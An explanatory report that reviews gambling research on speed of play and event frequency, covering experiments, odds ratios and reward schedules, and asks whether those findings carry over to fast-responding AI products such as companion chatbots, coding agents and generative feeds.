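# What gambling research on event frequency implies for rapid-feedback AI products

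## Event frequency and the comparison with AI products

Event frequency is the number of times a user can act and get an outcome in a given period. The term comes from gambling research, where each event is a bet and its settlement. For decades, researchers have linked games with a high event frequency to gambling problems. Their standard example is electronic gaming machines, such as slot machines and video lottery terminals.

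Many AI products also respond to a user within seconds. AI companions (chatbots for friendship, romance, roleplay or emotional support) answer each message almost at once. Task agents carry out multi-step work, such as writing software, after a single request. Generative feeds supply a continuous stream of AI-made images or videos. The resemblance to a slot machine is hard to evaluate because speed could affect gamblers in several ways, some of which depend on money.

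### Measures of speed

Harris and Griffiths (2017), in *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling*, compare a lottery that holds two draws a week with a machine that spins twelve times a minute. The machine allows 720 events an hour, so it could match a year's worth of lottery draws, 104, in 8 minutes and 40 seconds. The inter-event interval, the time from the start of one event to the start of the next, is five seconds for the machine and averages three and a half days for the lottery. Gambling papers often report this interval as the event frequency, so a "higher" frequency is a smaller number.

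Griffiths and Auer (2013), in *The irrelevancy of game-type*, distinguish event frequency from three related quantities. Bet frequency is the number of bets a person places in a given time; someone who buys ten tickets for one lottery draw has placed ten bets on one event. Event duration is how long the event lasts, about three seconds for a reel spin and two hours for a football match. Payout interval is the time between the outcome and when any winnings arrive. On a slot machine it is close to zero, and the player can stake the winnings again immediately. A scratchcard shows its result just as fast, but the buyer may have to return to a shop to collect, which can take hours or days.

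The event frequency of football betting depends on what counts as an event. If the whole match is one event, a person can bet on only one event in two hours, even though they may place over a hundred bets during play. If each free kick or yellow card is an event, the same match offers many events in quick succession. Griffiths and Auer use both definitions in the same paper.

In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards* set a minimum interval of 2.5 seconds for online slots and 5 seconds for most other online casino games, measured from the start of one game until the player can start the next. A game may finish in one second if the player has to wait out the rest of the interval, because the rule limits the spacing of games and not their duration.

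Griffiths and Auer argue that speed and frequency matter more to problem gambling than the type of game does. They give two imaginary examples: a slot machine that accepts one play a week, which they think would almost never cause a problem, and a lottery with a draw every few minutes, which would resemble the existing game of keno. Scratchcards are also fast, but Griffiths and Auer report that they have a low addictive potential, which they attribute to the slow payout. That explanation may be right, but it means that event frequency alone does not predict harm, even within gambling.

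The lottery's interval is about 60,000 times as long as the slot machine's, and the two games also differ in prizes, setting and much else. Comparing them therefore provides little evidence about the effect of halving an interval, which is the kind of change that regulators debate and that a software company might make.

### How speed raises losses

One effect of speed needs no psychology at all. The house edge is the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average. It is the complement of the "return to player": roulette with a single zero has a return of 97.3%, according to *The relationship between structural characteristics and gambling behaviour*, and so an edge of 2.7%. For a player who bets the same amount on every event,

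expected loss per hour = stake × house edge × events per hour.

A player who stakes £1 per spin against a 5% house edge, at one spin every 2.5 seconds, makes 3,600 ÷ 2.5 = 1,440 spins in an hour and has an expected loss of £1 × 0.05 × 1,440 = £72. At one spin every 5 seconds, the player makes 720 spins and the expected loss is £36. The faster machine costs twice as much per hour even if the player feels, believes and decides the same on both. The loss calculator on Know Your Odds, a Tasmanian gambling information site, uses the same relation, dividing the time spent by the seconds per spin.

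The result is an average over many spins, and a single evening can differ widely from it. In *Comments and Suggestions Regarding $120 Hourly Losses*, a submission on Australian gambling policy, Harrigan (2009) calculated the results of playing a slot game called Lucky Larry's Lobstermania. At 1,200 one-dollar spins an hour, the average loss would be about $90, but 5% of players would lose more than $854 in that hour and another 5% would finish at least $674 ahead. Slower play lowers the average loss, but the result of any one session is still unpredictable.

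Speed is also only one of the three terms. Online casino table games usually run more slowly than slots, but players lose more per minute on them (£1.12, compared with 31.8p on slots), according to the Gambling Commission's *Proposal 2*, the consultation response that introduced the five-second rule. Some respondents to that consultation warned that players might raise their stakes if games slowed down. In the example above, a player who moved from £1 to £2 a spin on the slower machine would be back at £72 an hour.

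A player with a fixed budget of £36 who stops when it is gone will lose £36 on either machine, after an average of half an hour on the fast one or an hour on the slow one. Speed raises total losses only for people who play for a set length of time or who find more money when their budget runs out.

This arithmetic does not apply to an AI product that is free or has a flat subscription, because an extra message costs the user nothing. It does not apply to time either, since an hour of chat takes an hour whether the replies are fast or slow. In such a product, speed can do harm only by making people stay longer than they meant to, return more often, or find it harder to stop. Metered products, which charge for each generation or unit of computing, are a partial exception, because faster use means faster spending.

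### Gambling disorder, problem gambling and heavy use

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic Criteria for 312.31 Gambling Disorder* define the disorder as persistent gambling that leads to significant impairment or distress, with at least four of nine signs within twelve months. The signs include repeated failure to cut back, restlessness when trying to stop, lying about the extent of gambling, returning another day to win back losses, and putting a relationship or job at risk. In 2013, the Association moved the disorder into the same category as substance addictions. Clark (2014) notes in *Disordered gambling* that it was then the only addiction in the category that didn't involve a drug.

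Survey researchers cannot examine each respondent clinically, so they screen for a broader category, problem gambling. They usually use the Problem Gambling Severity Index, in which respondents say how often in the past year they have, for example, bet more than they could afford to lose, borrowed money to gamble or felt guilty about gambling. Each of the nine answers scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more counts as problem gambling.

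Estimates of problem gambling depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* found that 2.4% of adults, or about 1.3 million people, scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index in 2025. *Chapter 7* of England's Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey for 2023/4, by Bennett, Spencer and colleagues, reports 0.4%. The surveys cover slightly different areas and years, but the Gambling Commission attributes a good part of the usual gap between online and in-person surveys to people under-reporting when an interviewer is present. Anyone comparing a rate of "AI addiction" with a rate of problem gambling should expect the same problem, and should first check that both surveys reached people in the same way.

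Three of the nine diagnostic signs make no sense without money: staking larger sums for the same excitement, chasing losses, and relying on others for a bailout. The other six would still make sense with "chatbot use" in place of "gambling", which is enough to reach the threshold of four. Five of the nine survey questions concern money. The questionnaire could be reworded for chatbot use, but a score of 8 would not necessarily indicate the same severity as on the original.

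Both instruments are meant to identify compulsive use, which a person repeatedly fails to limit despite wanting to and despite harm. It overlaps with heavy use, since people with gambling problems tend to gamble a lot, but neither implies the other. Bennett and colleagues point out that a heavy gambler who reports none of the nine experiences can score 0. The Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010), an Australian government inquiry, estimated that about 600,000 Australians played gaming machines at least weekly and that around 15% of them were problem gamblers. That rate is high enough to worry a regulator, but about 85% of weekly players of the archetypal fast product were not problem gamblers.

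Research on social media also suggests that time spent is a poor guide to compulsion. Zsila, Bognár and Shabahang (2026), in *Prolonged social media use is not fundamentally problematic*, surveyed a representative sample of 807 Hungarian adults about their hours of use and about symptoms such as failed attempts to cut down. In a model that also included styles of use, loneliness, social comparison and distress, the correlation between hours and symptoms was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Distress predicted the symptoms but not the hours. The hours were self-reported, and other studies cited in the paper find a weak or moderate link, so time spent may still have some bearing on compulsion. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction* likewise cites a warning that the amount of use is not enough to qualify a behaviour as an addiction.

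The distinction matters in practice for AI products because usage logs record messages, sessions and hours, which don't show whether someone is struggling to stop. A programmer who runs a coding agent for eight hours a day may be doing a job, while someone who spends forty minutes a night with an AI companion may have been trying to quit for months.

### The argument from gambling to AI

The case for treating fast AI products with the suspicion that fast gambling attracts can be laid out in four steps:

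1. Speed contributes to compulsive gambling.
2. It does so through a mechanism that does not need money.
3. AI products contain that mechanism.
4. Those products therefore carry a similar risk of compulsive use.

The claim about gambling itself is the most familiar of these, but the evidence for it is weaker than its familiarity suggests. Harris and Griffiths find the theories behind it persuasive on their face but describe the link between speed and problem gambling as "largely correlational". People who already have a problem may seek out fast games. Experiments that change a machine's speed can rule out that explanation, but they mostly record bets, excitement or difficulty in stopping within a laboratory session, which doesn't show whether faster games lead to a gambling disorder.

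The comparison with AI products depends mainly on whether the mechanism can work without money. Several proposed mechanisms don't involve money. For example, closely spaced rewards might strengthen a habit faster, rapid play might absorb people until they lose track of their surroundings, and a game without pauses might leave no time to reconsider. Others depend on the stake. A fast game produces losses quickly, which gives the player a reason to chase them, and a quick payout lets the player bet the money again immediately. Clark notes that gambling involves no drug and suggests that mistaken beliefs about chance, such as the illusion of control, may also be needed to make it addictive. If so, a fast product in which nobody bets on chance might lack something necessary for addiction. A user who is convinced that one more rewording of a prompt will produce the perfect result could hold a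 similar belief, but this is a conjecture about a different activity.

To show that AI products share the mechanism that makes fast gambling dangerous, one has to name that mechanism and find it at work in the product. Speed alone is not enough, since light switches and pocket calculators also respond at once. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 45 described failed attempts to cut down and 63 described interference with other parts of life. These people had already decided that they had a problem, so the figures don't measure how common it is. The common thread in the paper's analysis is that users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort. That is almost the reverse of a slot machine,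 which pays out unpredictably and on most plays not at all. Compulsive chatbot use may therefore be real but have little to do with what makes fast gambling dangerous.

AI products could be unsafe even if the argument fails, because emotional attachment or escape from distress might lead to compulsive use at any speed. If the argument succeeds, "similar" may still mean similar in kind or similar in size, and the first three steps, even if all true, establish only that the risks are similar in kind. The size of the risk would depend on how strongly the mechanism acts in each product, who uses it, and what they could lose.

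### Events and rewards in three kinds of product

Before anyone can test the argument, "event" and "reward" need a meaning outside gambling. The table gives the most natural candidates.

| Product | What starts an event | What ends it | Possible rewards | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chat | The user sends a message | The reply is complete | Affection, agreement, a new turn in a story | The reward may lie in the relationship or plot and not in any one reply |
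| Agent run | The user gives a task | The agent returns a result | Working code, a finished document, visible progress | One run contains many smaller outcomes, and several runs can overlap |
| Generative feed | The user swipes or submits a prompt | A clip has played or a new image appears | Amusement, novelty, pride in one's own creation, likes | Watching and making are different cycles with different speeds |

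Companion chat fits the gambling model best because each message and reply form a clear pair. But the user also helps set the pace, since reading and typing fill much of the time between messages. Someone who sends a message every thirty seconds goes through 120 events an hour, a sixth of the rate of the five-second slot machine. Cutting the reply time from three seconds to one would barely change that figure. It is also uncertain what counts as one event. Shen and colleagues quote users absorbed in long storylines, for whom the meaningful outcome may be the end of a scene many messages later.

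With task agents, it is harder to say what counts as one event. If the event is the whole run, an agent that works for an hour has an event frequency closer to that of a football match than a slot machine. If the event is each passed test or edited file, the frequency may be very high, but only for a user who watches the run. A user who runs several agents at once can also have frequent events even when each run is long. British rules forbid online casinos from offering the equivalent, which is tools for playing several games at the same time. Agents also have something like a payout interval, because code can appear to work when the run ends and turn out to be broken a day later.

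The physical rhythm of a feed is close to that of a slot machine. Each gesture brings up one new item, ending one event and starting the next. Autoplay removes the gesture, and with it the "action" in the definition. People who also make clips go through a slower cycle of prompting and waiting, and any likes from other users arrive even later.

The hardest part of the comparison is identifying what counts as a reward. A gambling payout is a sum of money that an observer can count, whatever the player feels about it. The value of a kind reply or a funny clip exists mostly for the user, so a sound test needs evidence of reward other than continued use, such as the user's rating of each reply or a record of whether the code ran. If continued use counted as evidence of reward, the argument would be circular, because every product that people keep using would turn out to contain the mechanism.

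## Whether faster games cause more gambling harm

People who play slot machines or gamble online are much more likely to have a gambling problem than people who buy lottery tickets. *A meta-analysis of problem gambling risk factors in the general adult population* (Allami et al., 2021) pooled 104 surveys and ranked 57 possible risk factors by how strongly they were linked to problem gambling. Internet gambling ranked first and gaming machines outside casinos second, both well ahead of depression, drug use and a family history of gambling problems.

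The meta-analysis reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of a gambling problem among players of a game with the odds among everyone else. The odds are the number of people with a problem divided by the number without one. In the typical survey, about 2% of people who did not play machines had a gambling problem, so the odds ratio of 7.20 for machines implies a rate of about 13% among players. For weekly lotteries the ratio is 1.36, which implies a rate of about 4% among players if the rate among non-players is 3%. These figures count people at moderate risk as having a problem, which is a lower threshold than the score of 8 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index.

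| Form of gambling | Approximate pace | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet gambling of any kind | Varies | 7.59 (5.24–10.99) |
| Machines outside casinos | Seconds | 7.20 (5.82–8.90) |
| Poker | Minutes | 5.39 (4.27–6.82) |
| Casino table games | About a minute | 4.91 (4.34–5.55) |
| Daily lottery | One day | 4.69 (3.45–6.36) |
| Keno | Minutes | 4.62 (3.42–6.24) |
| Machines in casinos | Seconds | 3.61 (2.91–4.48) |
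| Scratchcards | Seconds | 2.68 (2.30–3.11) |
| Weekly lottery | Days | 1.36 (1.14–1.62) |

The odds ratios come from Allami and colleagues; the paces are rough figures added for this report. Griffiths and Auer propose that, as a general rule, a higher event frequency makes a gambling activity more likely to cause problems. The top and bottom of the table fit that rule, as does the gap between daily and weekly lotteries, but the middle fits it badly. Scratchcards are about as fast as slot machines but rank below a lottery with one draw a day. Machines outside casinos have twice the odds ratio of machines inside them, although there is no obvious reason why the machines outside would be faster. Only four surveys measured casino machines separately, so that estimate may change, but the difference suggests that easy access matters, or that different people play in the two places.

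Slot machines differ from lotteries in many ways. Wall, Wennberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Systematic Assessment of Gambling Type Involvement* that machines combine speed and continuous play with lights and sounds that encourage gambling, while lotteries are slow, intermittent and plain. Stakes and opening hours also differ, and an online casino is available all night on a phone. A survey that compares whole products therefore cannot show how much any one feature contributes to the difference in harm.

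The players differ as well, and the pooled odds ratios do not adjust for age, sex or anything else. Young men have high rates of problem gambling whatever they play. The survey *Risk Factors of At-Risk/Problem Gambling Among Young Adult Spanish Students* gives an idea of how much adjustment can matter. Its model also included other games, the age at which people started gambling and whether they gambled online, and produced odds ratios of 2.11 for machines and 1.46 for lotteries. The lottery figure was not statistically significant, but the two confidence intervals overlap widely.

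### The dispute over involvement

Most people with a gambling problem play several games, so a link between slot machines and problem gambling could arise because people who play many games are likely to play slot machines too. LaPlante and colleagues examined this possibility in 2011 with data on 8,968 British gamblers. After they accounted for the number of games each person played, most of the links between problem gambling and the 15 individual games became too weak to distinguish from zero, and betting on horses appeared to protect people.

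Griffiths and Auer cite this result as evidence that the type of game is irrelevant, and write that no specific type remained associated with disordered gambling. *The Gambling Consumption Mediation Model (GCMM)* (Brosowski, Olason and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the result with one exception, which is that virtual gaming machines, a kind of electronic gaming machine, still predicted problems after the adjustment. The result is also weak support for a theory about speed, because speed is a property of the game. If playing slot machines doesn't help predict problems once we know how many games a person plays, the speed of slot machines doesn't either.

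Griffiths and Auer could reply that fast games make people heavily involved. If so, adjusting for involvement removes part of the effect that the analysis is supposed to measure. Suppose that 100 people take up slot machines and another 100 take up the lottery. Ten of the slot players develop a problem and start playing three more games to win back their losses. Nobody else has a problem or plays a second game. An analyst who compares people with equal involvement will find no problem gamblers among the 90 slot players and 100 lottery players who play one game, and no lottery players to compare with the ten slot players who play four. The number of games predicts problem gambling perfectly and the choice of first game adds nothing to the prediction, even though slot machines caused all ten cases.

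The same figures could also arise if ten people with an appetite for any kind of gambling tried four games each, happened to start with slot machines, and would have developed problems anyway. In that case the adjustment gives the right answer. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it does not show whether the problem or the wide range of games came first.

There are also statistical objections. Mazar, Zorn and colleagues (2020), in *Gambling formats, involvement, and problem gambling*, point out that playing many games is an aspect of problem gambling, so including it in a model will tend to weaken the apparent effects of other predictors. Researchers also usually calculate involvement by adding up the answers about individual games, so the model contains much of the same information twice.

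Brosowski and colleagues summarise 14 studies that made adjustments of this kind. Adjustment usually weakened the links between games and gambling problems, but links often remained for machines and casino games. In a survey of 274 gamblers in Massachusetts, every link disappeared. In a survey of 11,177 Australian gamblers, large risks remained for electronic gaming machines and casino table games. A German analysis of 15,165 gamblers still found the highest risks for gaming machines, internet casino games, keno, casino table games and some sports betting. The studies defined problem gambling differently, and one relied on a single question about whether people thought they had a problem.

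Mazar and colleagues grouped people by how many forms of gambling they took part in at least monthly, rather than adjusting for that number. Their sample contained 5,852 regular gamblers in Massachusetts, of whom 446 (7.6%) were problem gamblers. The rate was 12.5% among those whose only regular gambling was in casinos and 36.2% among casino gamblers with at least three other regular forms, although bingo players with that much involvement had a still higher rate. Of all the problem gamblers, 43.5% regularly took part in only one or two forms, so a problem can develop without a wide range of games. The survey did not separate slot machines from casino tables, so it provides limited evidence about speed.

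Wall and colleagues found an even sharper contrast among 603 Swedes, about half of whom had sought help. Their questionnaire scores the severity of gambling problems from 0 to 62, and a score of 20 or more indicates gambling disorder. People who named only slots as a problem averaged 28.4, and naming other categories as well made no significant difference. People who named only lotteries averaged 8.1, but those who named lotteries and one other category averaged 24.4. Slots had a correlation of 0.52 with severity, and lotteries had none. These figures need some discounting because respondents were asked which games had already harmed them, so a link with severity was partly built in.

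Brosowski and colleagues examined whether involvement in gambling could explain why some games are linked to problem gambling. Using data from 4,422 Icelandic gamblers, they estimated how much of each game's link was explained by the number of games people played, how often they played that game, how much they spent, and other factors. The number of games played was the main factor for ten of the fifteen games. For gaming machines, scratchcards, live betting and two forms of poker, the main factor was how often people played that game. However, the study measured this in days per week or month, not speed of play within a session, and these five games include both fast and slow ones. Only 55 people in the sample had moderate or severe problems, and the researchers assumed that playing leads to problems, not the reverse.

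This research gives reasonable grounds to think that some games are riskier than others, even for people who play few other games, but it does not show that speed is the reason.

### How gambling changes the speed of play

Problem gamblers could also play fast games, or play the same games faster, because of their gambling problem or because they have had more practice. In an early British arcade experiment described by Harris and Griffiths, regular players made eight gambles a minute and occasional players made six. None of the players had a gambling problem. The occasional players asked more confused questions as they played, which suggests that the regulars were faster because they knew the machines.

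In an experiment described in *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, Ferrari and colleagues recruited 60 students who had never played slot machines and had them play 200 spins on each of three visits about a week apart. The students sped up within each visit and from one visit to the next. In the records of real online gambling analysed in *Winning and losing in online gambling*, players placed the next bet sooner after a loss than after a win. Rapid betting may therefore reflect experience or a losing streak.

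People with a gambling problem may also seek out fast games. Thompson and colleagues interviewed 48 British gamblers. Most of the problem gamblers preferred simple, fast games, and Harris and Griffiths quote one who gave up table roulette for machines because "it wasn't quick enough for me". Regular gamblers without a problem tended to prefer slower, more complex games, which made their money last longer. These preferences alone could produce a link between fast games and problem gambling.

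### Experiments that changed the speed

An experiment can rule out these explanations because the researcher sets the machine's speed. Harris and Griffiths found nine relevant experiments published between 1991 and 2016. One was the arcade study, which measured speed without changing it. The table shows the designs of the other eight, listed by lead researcher. "Pathological gambling" is the older name for gambling disorder.

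| Experiment | Participants | Seconds per game | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loba | 60 regular players, 29 of them pathological gamblers | Not reported | Laboratory |
| Blaszczynski | More than 400 gamblers | 3 or 5 | Hotels and clubs |
| Delfabbro | 24 gamblers, 10 of them problem gamblers | 3.5 or 5 | Laboratory |
| Sharpe | 779 gamblers | 3.5 or 5 | Hotels and gambling venues |
| Ladouceur and Sévigny | 43 mostly infrequent gamblers, none with a problem | 5 or 15 | Laboratory |
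| Linnet | 15 pathological gamblers and 15 others | 2 or 3 | Laboratory |
| Chóliz | 10 problem gamblers in treatment | 2 or 10 | Laboratory |
| Mentzoni | 62 students, 3 of whom the analysis left out | 0.4, 1.7 or 3 | Laboratory |

The two large experiments took place in real venues, but they tested a difference of only 1.5 or 2 seconds. The laboratory studies covered a wider range of speeds with far fewer people. Ladouceur and Sévigny's "fast" machine was as slow as Sharpe's "slow" one, so the labels are not comparable across papers. The studies also measured different outcomes, and an effect on one does not imply an effect on the others.

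### Number of bets and time spent

Participants usually played more games on faster machines. This was true in Delfabbro's experiment and in Ladouceur and Sévigny's. In Chóliz's, they played an average of 56 games when the result came after two seconds and 39 when it came after ten. Much of the increase is simply because more games fit into the same period when each one is shorter.

Participants in Chóliz's study played fewer slow games than fast ones but spent more than three times as long on the slow games. If each fast game took exactly two seconds and each slow game ten, 56 fast games would last just under two minutes and 39 slow games would last six and a half. Which speed kept people playing more therefore depends on whether researchers count games or minutes. Chóliz also changed the wait for the reward along with the speed of the game, and either could have affected how long people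 continued.

Sharpe's experiment, the largest of the eight, found no significant difference between machines with 3.5-second and 5-second cycles in the number of bets or the time spent. That is a little surprising, because the faster machine allows 43% more games per hour. Players may not have started each game as soon as they could. Harris and Griffiths suggest that they may also have played more slowly and carefully because researchers were watching. The experiment included too few problem gamblers to show whether speed affected them differently.

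Harris and Griffiths conclude that faster games generally encourage more bets and longer play, but the evidence they describe supports the claim about bets better than the one about time. By their account, none of the eight experiments found that people in general played significantly longer on a faster machine. The pathological gamblers in Linnet's study played longer than the other participants, but at both speeds.

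The largest body of data on actual players comes from *The relationship between structural characteristics and gambling behaviour*, in which Auer and Griffiths analysed the accounts of 43,731 customers of a European online casino. They examined 763,490 sessions in which the customer played only one type of game. Using an algorithm, they found that the interval between bets was the feature that best separated sessions with many bets from sessions with few. Sessions on games with an average interval below 11.79 seconds contained 241 bets on average, compared with 39 for sessions on slower games.

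Much of this sixfold difference follows from the pace of the games. The average interval between bets was about 6 seconds on slots and 54 seconds on live roulette, so someone who spent half an hour on each would make almost nine times as many bets on slots. Slots sessions also lasted longer, averaging 67 minutes compared with 36 for live roulette. But customers chose their own games, and the average bet was €1.15 on slots and €27.83 on live roulette. A person with a fixed budget can play for much longer at slots stakes, whatever the speed.

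The study also used a simpler statistical model to predict the number of bets in a session from nine features of the games, which together explained only 7.7% of the variation. With the other eight features held constant, a longer interval was associated with slightly more bets, the opposite of what the algorithm's split suggests. But those eight included the average session length and the variability of the interval, which are so closely related to speed that the model can't isolate the effect of speed. Neither result is a good estimate of what would happen if the casino slowed down a particular game.

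### Money

Three of the experiments on gaming machines found no significant effect of speed on the money people spent or lost. In Sharpe's, players lost similar amounts at 3.5 and 5 seconds. In Delfabbro's, participants played more games on the faster machines without spending significantly more. Ladouceur and Sévigny found no difference in spending even between 5 and 15 seconds, but their participants may have been too bored for speed to matter. They gambled only once every couple of months and rated their motivation to continue at about 2.5 out of 10.

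In Mentzoni's experiment, bet size did not differ overall between the three machine speeds. But on the fastest machine, participants with some signs of a gambling problem placed larger bets than those with none. On the slower machines, the difference between the two groups was not significant. This may mean that speed makes vulnerable people take greater risks, but the 59 students were divided by speed and then by history of gambling problems, so each group was very small.

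A later laboratory experiment did find that speed affected spending. In *An initial investigation of individual rate-of-play preferences* (Worhunsky and Rogers, 2018), 72 men who gambled regularly played simulated slot machines at their own preferred speed, at a faster speed and at a slower one. On average, each game took 0.84 seconds less on the faster machine and 0.93 seconds more on the slower one. After two compulsory minutes on each machine, the men could continue for up to two more. They spent more in this optional time on the fast machine, but they did not place larger bets or stay longer. The increase therefore seems to come from fitting more games into the same time, as in the calculation of hourly losses. The machines also paid back about 130% of what players staked, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to losing.

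The clearest evidence that slowing a game reduces the money people gamble comes from an experiment by Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2022), *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game*. They recruited 1,002 British adults who had played online roulette before and gave each £4 to gamble with and the chance to win real money. Everyone played the same commercial game with a maximum stake of £2, but one group was limited to one spin every 60 seconds. Spins averaged 21 seconds apart in the ordinary game and 89 seconds apart in the slowed one, according to CQUniversity, where Newall was a research fellow.

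The slowed group gambled less money in total because they made fewer spins. Any increase in bet size, which some respondents to the British consultation feared, was too small to offset this. Researchers quoted in Nottingham Trent University's *High speed gambling reduces self control even among non problem gamblers* (2020) warned that players of slower slot machines might also play more lines or stay longer.

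Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024) report in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* that the slowed roulette group gambled less money over a longer time. This is plausible because when each spin takes 89 seconds instead of 21, a player who makes a quarter as many spins still spends slightly more time on the game. That may be a good exchange for someone whose main problem is debt, but it may not be for someone who neglects work or family to gamble.

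The size of the change also makes it harder to generalize from the experiment to other products. The interval became more than four times as long, whereas the field experiments on slot machines less than doubled it. The participants came from an online research panel and gambled with money they had been given, not their own. The result is good evidence that a large slowdown reduces the amount people stake on roulette in the short run, but much weaker evidence about the effect of adding two seconds to the interval on a slot machine.

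Such research is rare. Riley and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of protective measures for gamblers, published between January 2015 and July 2022, and the roulette experiment was the only one on speed of play. Twelve were on voluntary self-exclusion, in which gamblers ban themselves from a venue or website.

A more recent experiment tested auto-play, which lets a gambler start a series of spins with one instruction. In *Offering an auto-play feature likely increases total gambling activity at online slot-machines*, Jonsson, Carlbring and Lindner (2024) arranged for a Swedish online casino to offer the feature for a set period on 40 slot machines, with 40 matched machines for comparison. They concluded that it probably increased gambling. Auto-play removes the player's delay between spins, but it also removes the need to decide on each one, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of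 speed. It is useful here mainly because it shows that researchers can change a product for real gamblers and measure the effect on total play.

### Enjoyment and preferred speed

Many players find fast machines more exciting. Participants in Delfabbro's experiment rated the 3.5-second machines more exciting than the 5-second ones, and preferred them. In Ladouceur and Sévigny's experiment, 67% of those on the 15-second machine wanted it to go faster, compared with 33% of those on the 5-second machine. In Linnet's study, pathological gamblers reported more excitement than the other participants at two seconds per game, but not significantly more at three.

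Harris and Griffiths call the preference for faster games a consistent finding, but their review includes exceptions. The students in Mentzoni's study did not enjoy the fastest machine more than the slower ones. In Blaszczynski's experiment, players were less satisfied with the slower machines, but the difference in enjoyment was not statistically significant and the largest gap in ratings was under 9%. Only 14% of the players could identify how the researchers had changed the machines.

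Worhunsky and Rogers inferred each man's preferred speed from how he played. They gave him pairs of simulated machines identical except for speed, and recorded which he played more. The speeds in each new pair were closer to his apparent preference, until they differed by less than a quarter of a second or he had completed 11 rounds. The preferred time per game ranged from 0.3 to 7.3 seconds. Men with more severe gambling problems did not prefer faster machines, which conflicts with the idea that problem gamblers as a group seek out speed.

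That result is tentative because the procedure reached the intended precision for only 34 of the 72 men, and was less likely to do so for men with more gambling problems. But the wide range of preferences complicates the idea of a single dangerous speed, since a three-second machine would seem slow to some of these men and fast to others. When the researchers later asked which of three machines the men would most like to play again, their answers were unrelated to speed, and they favoured the machine on which they had felt luckiest.

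Enjoyment is an uncertain guide to harm. People may use a product more because they like it more, as they might a more comfortable chair. Excitement is evidence of compulsion only if it predicts that people will continue when they want to stop.

### Difficulty stopping

Two of the experiments come closer to measuring compulsive use because they looked at whether people could stop. In Loba's experiment, pathological gamblers reported more difficulty stopping than other regular players when the game ran faster with the sound on. Either the speed or the sound could have been responsible. Without a report of the actual speeds, we also can't tell how much faster the game ran.

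In Linnet's experiment, the researchers recorded how many people kept playing until someone told them to stop. On the two-second machine, 60% of the pathological gamblers did, compared with 6.7% of the others. On the three-second machine, the figures were 40% and 20%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. At first sight, the extra second seems to have removed much of the gap between the groups.

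With 15 people in each group, these percentages represent very few individuals. Nine pathological gamblers played to the end on the faster machine and six on the slower one. Among the other participants, one did so on the faster machine and three on the slower one. So part of the narrowing came from people without a gambling problem, who were slightly more persistent when the game was slower. Concluding that speed mattered would require a direct test of whether the gap between the groups changed, not just one significant comparison and one non-significant one. With samples this small, such a test could detect only a very large change. The researchers also could not control how much the machines paid out, so some people may have continued because they were winning.

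Blaszczynski's much larger experiment found almost no effect on a milder measure, the intention to keep playing. 54% of players on the ordinary machines said they meant to continue, compared with 53% on the modified ones. Players who intend to continue may still be able to stop, and the sample included many people who had no trouble stopping. The Nottingham Trent experiment linked faster gambling to a weaker ability to hold back a response, which suggests one way that speed might make stopping harder, but it too measured a short-term effect.

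The evidence on stopping is therefore suggestive for people who already have a gambling problem, but there is very little evidence for everyone else. It cannot show that fast games cause gambling problems, because the pathological gamblers in the experiments had developed their problem before they were selected.

### Lasting harm

None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether speed causes lasting harm. To measure an effect on gambling disorder, researchers would have to assign people to faster or slower products for a long period and then compare debts, failed attempts to cut down and other symptoms.

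Account data could cover the necessary time, but they seldom include a measure of harm. Auer and Griffiths calculated each session's theoretical loss, the expected loss on the money staked. Game features explained only 4.4% of its variation. In a model that also included the player's bets, wins, age and sex, each extra second between bets was associated with a theoretical loss about €0.50 lower, and the average was €25.90 per session. A loss of that size could be trivial for one customer and serious for another, and researchers can't tell which from the casino's records.

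Some researchers have used self-exclusion as an approximate sign of harm. Auer and Griffiths describe a study by Ukhov and colleagues of what predicted self-exclusion related to problem gambling among 10,000 online gamblers. The best predictor was the number of bets per active day for sports bettors, and the amount of money spent for casino players, who had the faster games. This is a reason not to treat the number of bets as a measure of harm, but it does not rule out an effect of speed, since faster play can increase spending.

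A direct test would need a large sample because gambling disorder is uncommon. If a slower product reduced the rate of problem gambling from 2% to 1.5%, the standard formula gives a sample of nearly 11,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among regular machine players, with a starting rate of 15%, about 2,000 people per group would be enough to detect a fall to 12%. The largest experiment on slot machine speed had 779 participants in total and followed none of them over time. The casino in Auer and Griffiths's study had more than 43,000 customers in under five months, so an operator of that size could run such a trial if it agreed to vary the speed and survey its players afterwards.

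## How the timing and uncertainty of rewards affect learning

No long-term experiments have tested whether speed causes lasting harm, so the expectation that it does rests largely on theories of how rewards shape behaviour. These theories emphasise that gambling rewards are unpredictable and that fast games deliver more of them per hour. Animal studies provide fairly good evidence that unpredictability matters. The idea that more rewards per hour teach a habit faster has weaker support, and a mouse experiment published in 2026 contradicts it for rewards spaced 30 seconds to ten minutes apart.

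### Variable-ratio schedules

On a variable-ratio schedule, a reward follows an unpredictable number of actions. A rat might get a food pellet after pressing a lever twice, then after seven more presses, then after three more, with an average of four. On a fixed-ratio schedule, the rat would get a pellet after every fourth press. A slot machine works like a variable-ratio schedule on which every spin has the same chance of winning, whatever came before. The reward doesn't have to be money. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* (2025) gives the example of a video game in which a player gets a rare item after killing an enemy an unpredictable number of times.

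*Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction* (Zack, St. George and Clark, 2020) points out that researchers have long known intermittent rewards produce persistent behaviour. Part of the reason may be that when rewards are unpredictable, an animal takes longer to find out that they have stopped. If a lever has always given a reward on every fourth press, four unrewarded presses in a row show that something has changed. If each press has a one-in-four chance of a reward, ten presses in a row will go unrewarded about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰) even when the lever is working normally.

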